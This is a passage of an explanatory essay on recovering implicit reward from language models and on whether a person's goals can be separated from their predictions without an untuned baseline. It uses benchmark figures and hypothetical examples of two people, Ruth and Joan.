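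On a test of choosing the better of two answers, the method averaged 70.2%, about the same as the best of four specially trained reward models (70.1%). Tuning a mathematics model on a reward extracted from the model itself raised its average score on five sets of problems from 33.0% to 38.8%.

These results show that probable answers are often good answers, at least for models like these, but not that probability and goodness are the same thing. A myth that half the population believes could get as high a reward as the truth. The 70.2% also came from a model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions, so people's preferences had probably shaped its probabilities. Li and colleagues accept that this method can recover only comparisons between answers, not the true reward itself, and warn that a model tuned on its own reward could amplify its biases.

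The extracted reward also changes with the instructions. When prompted to judge as an academic would, the model agreed with academic preferences 77% of the time. With a prompt describing someone in entertainment, it agreed with those same preferences only 30% of the time. We would expect this from a system that predicts what different people prefer. Such a system can adopt many people's goals for a conversation without keeping any of them. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) similarly says that tuning constrains a model's behaviour but may not produce human-like motivation.

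### Does a person have an untuned baseline?

A good enough brain scan could in principle find a person's goals without a baseline if the weak claim is true. But if the strong claim is true, a person may be more like a tuned language model, with predictions and goals already multiplied together. To separate them, a machine would need to know what the person would have predicted and done without the goals.

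Developers can save a copy of a model before they tune it, but there is no earlier version of Ruth without goals to compare her with. Newborn Ruth wouldn't work, because she had no expectations about umbrellas and evolution had already given her goals such as staying warm and fed. When Rafailov and colleagues lack the original model, they approximate it by training a model on the answers people preferred. The closest equivalent for Ruth would be a model of how people generally behave. But comparing her with other people would reveal only what is unusual about her. Nearly everyone avoids pain, so her reward for avoiding it would come out close to zero.

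Standard inverse reinforcement learning already uses a baseline. Joan asks for help 12% of the time, and the method gives asking a value of −2 only because its baseline is that someone with nothing at stake would ask half the time. If shyness or habit would make her ask 12% of the time anyway, the value is 0. If she would otherwise ask only 5% of the time, the value is about +0.95, which means something makes her more likely to ask. Her behaviour is the same in each case, and the researcher has to choose the baseline before seeing any of it.

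A machine could instead compare Ruth with her earlier self, as researchers compare a model before and after tuning. This would show how she has changed, but not whether her goals or her beliefs changed, because rewards in the tuning formula and evidence in Bayes' rule both multiply the odds of an answer. A model that goes from 50/50 to 80/20 in favor of A may have received a reward 1.39 higher for A, or it may have seen evidence that is four times as likely if A is true as if it is false. Developers can tell which because they know how they trained the model. For Ruth, reward and evidence often come together. Her damp winter by the sea taught her what living there is like and also made her miserable.
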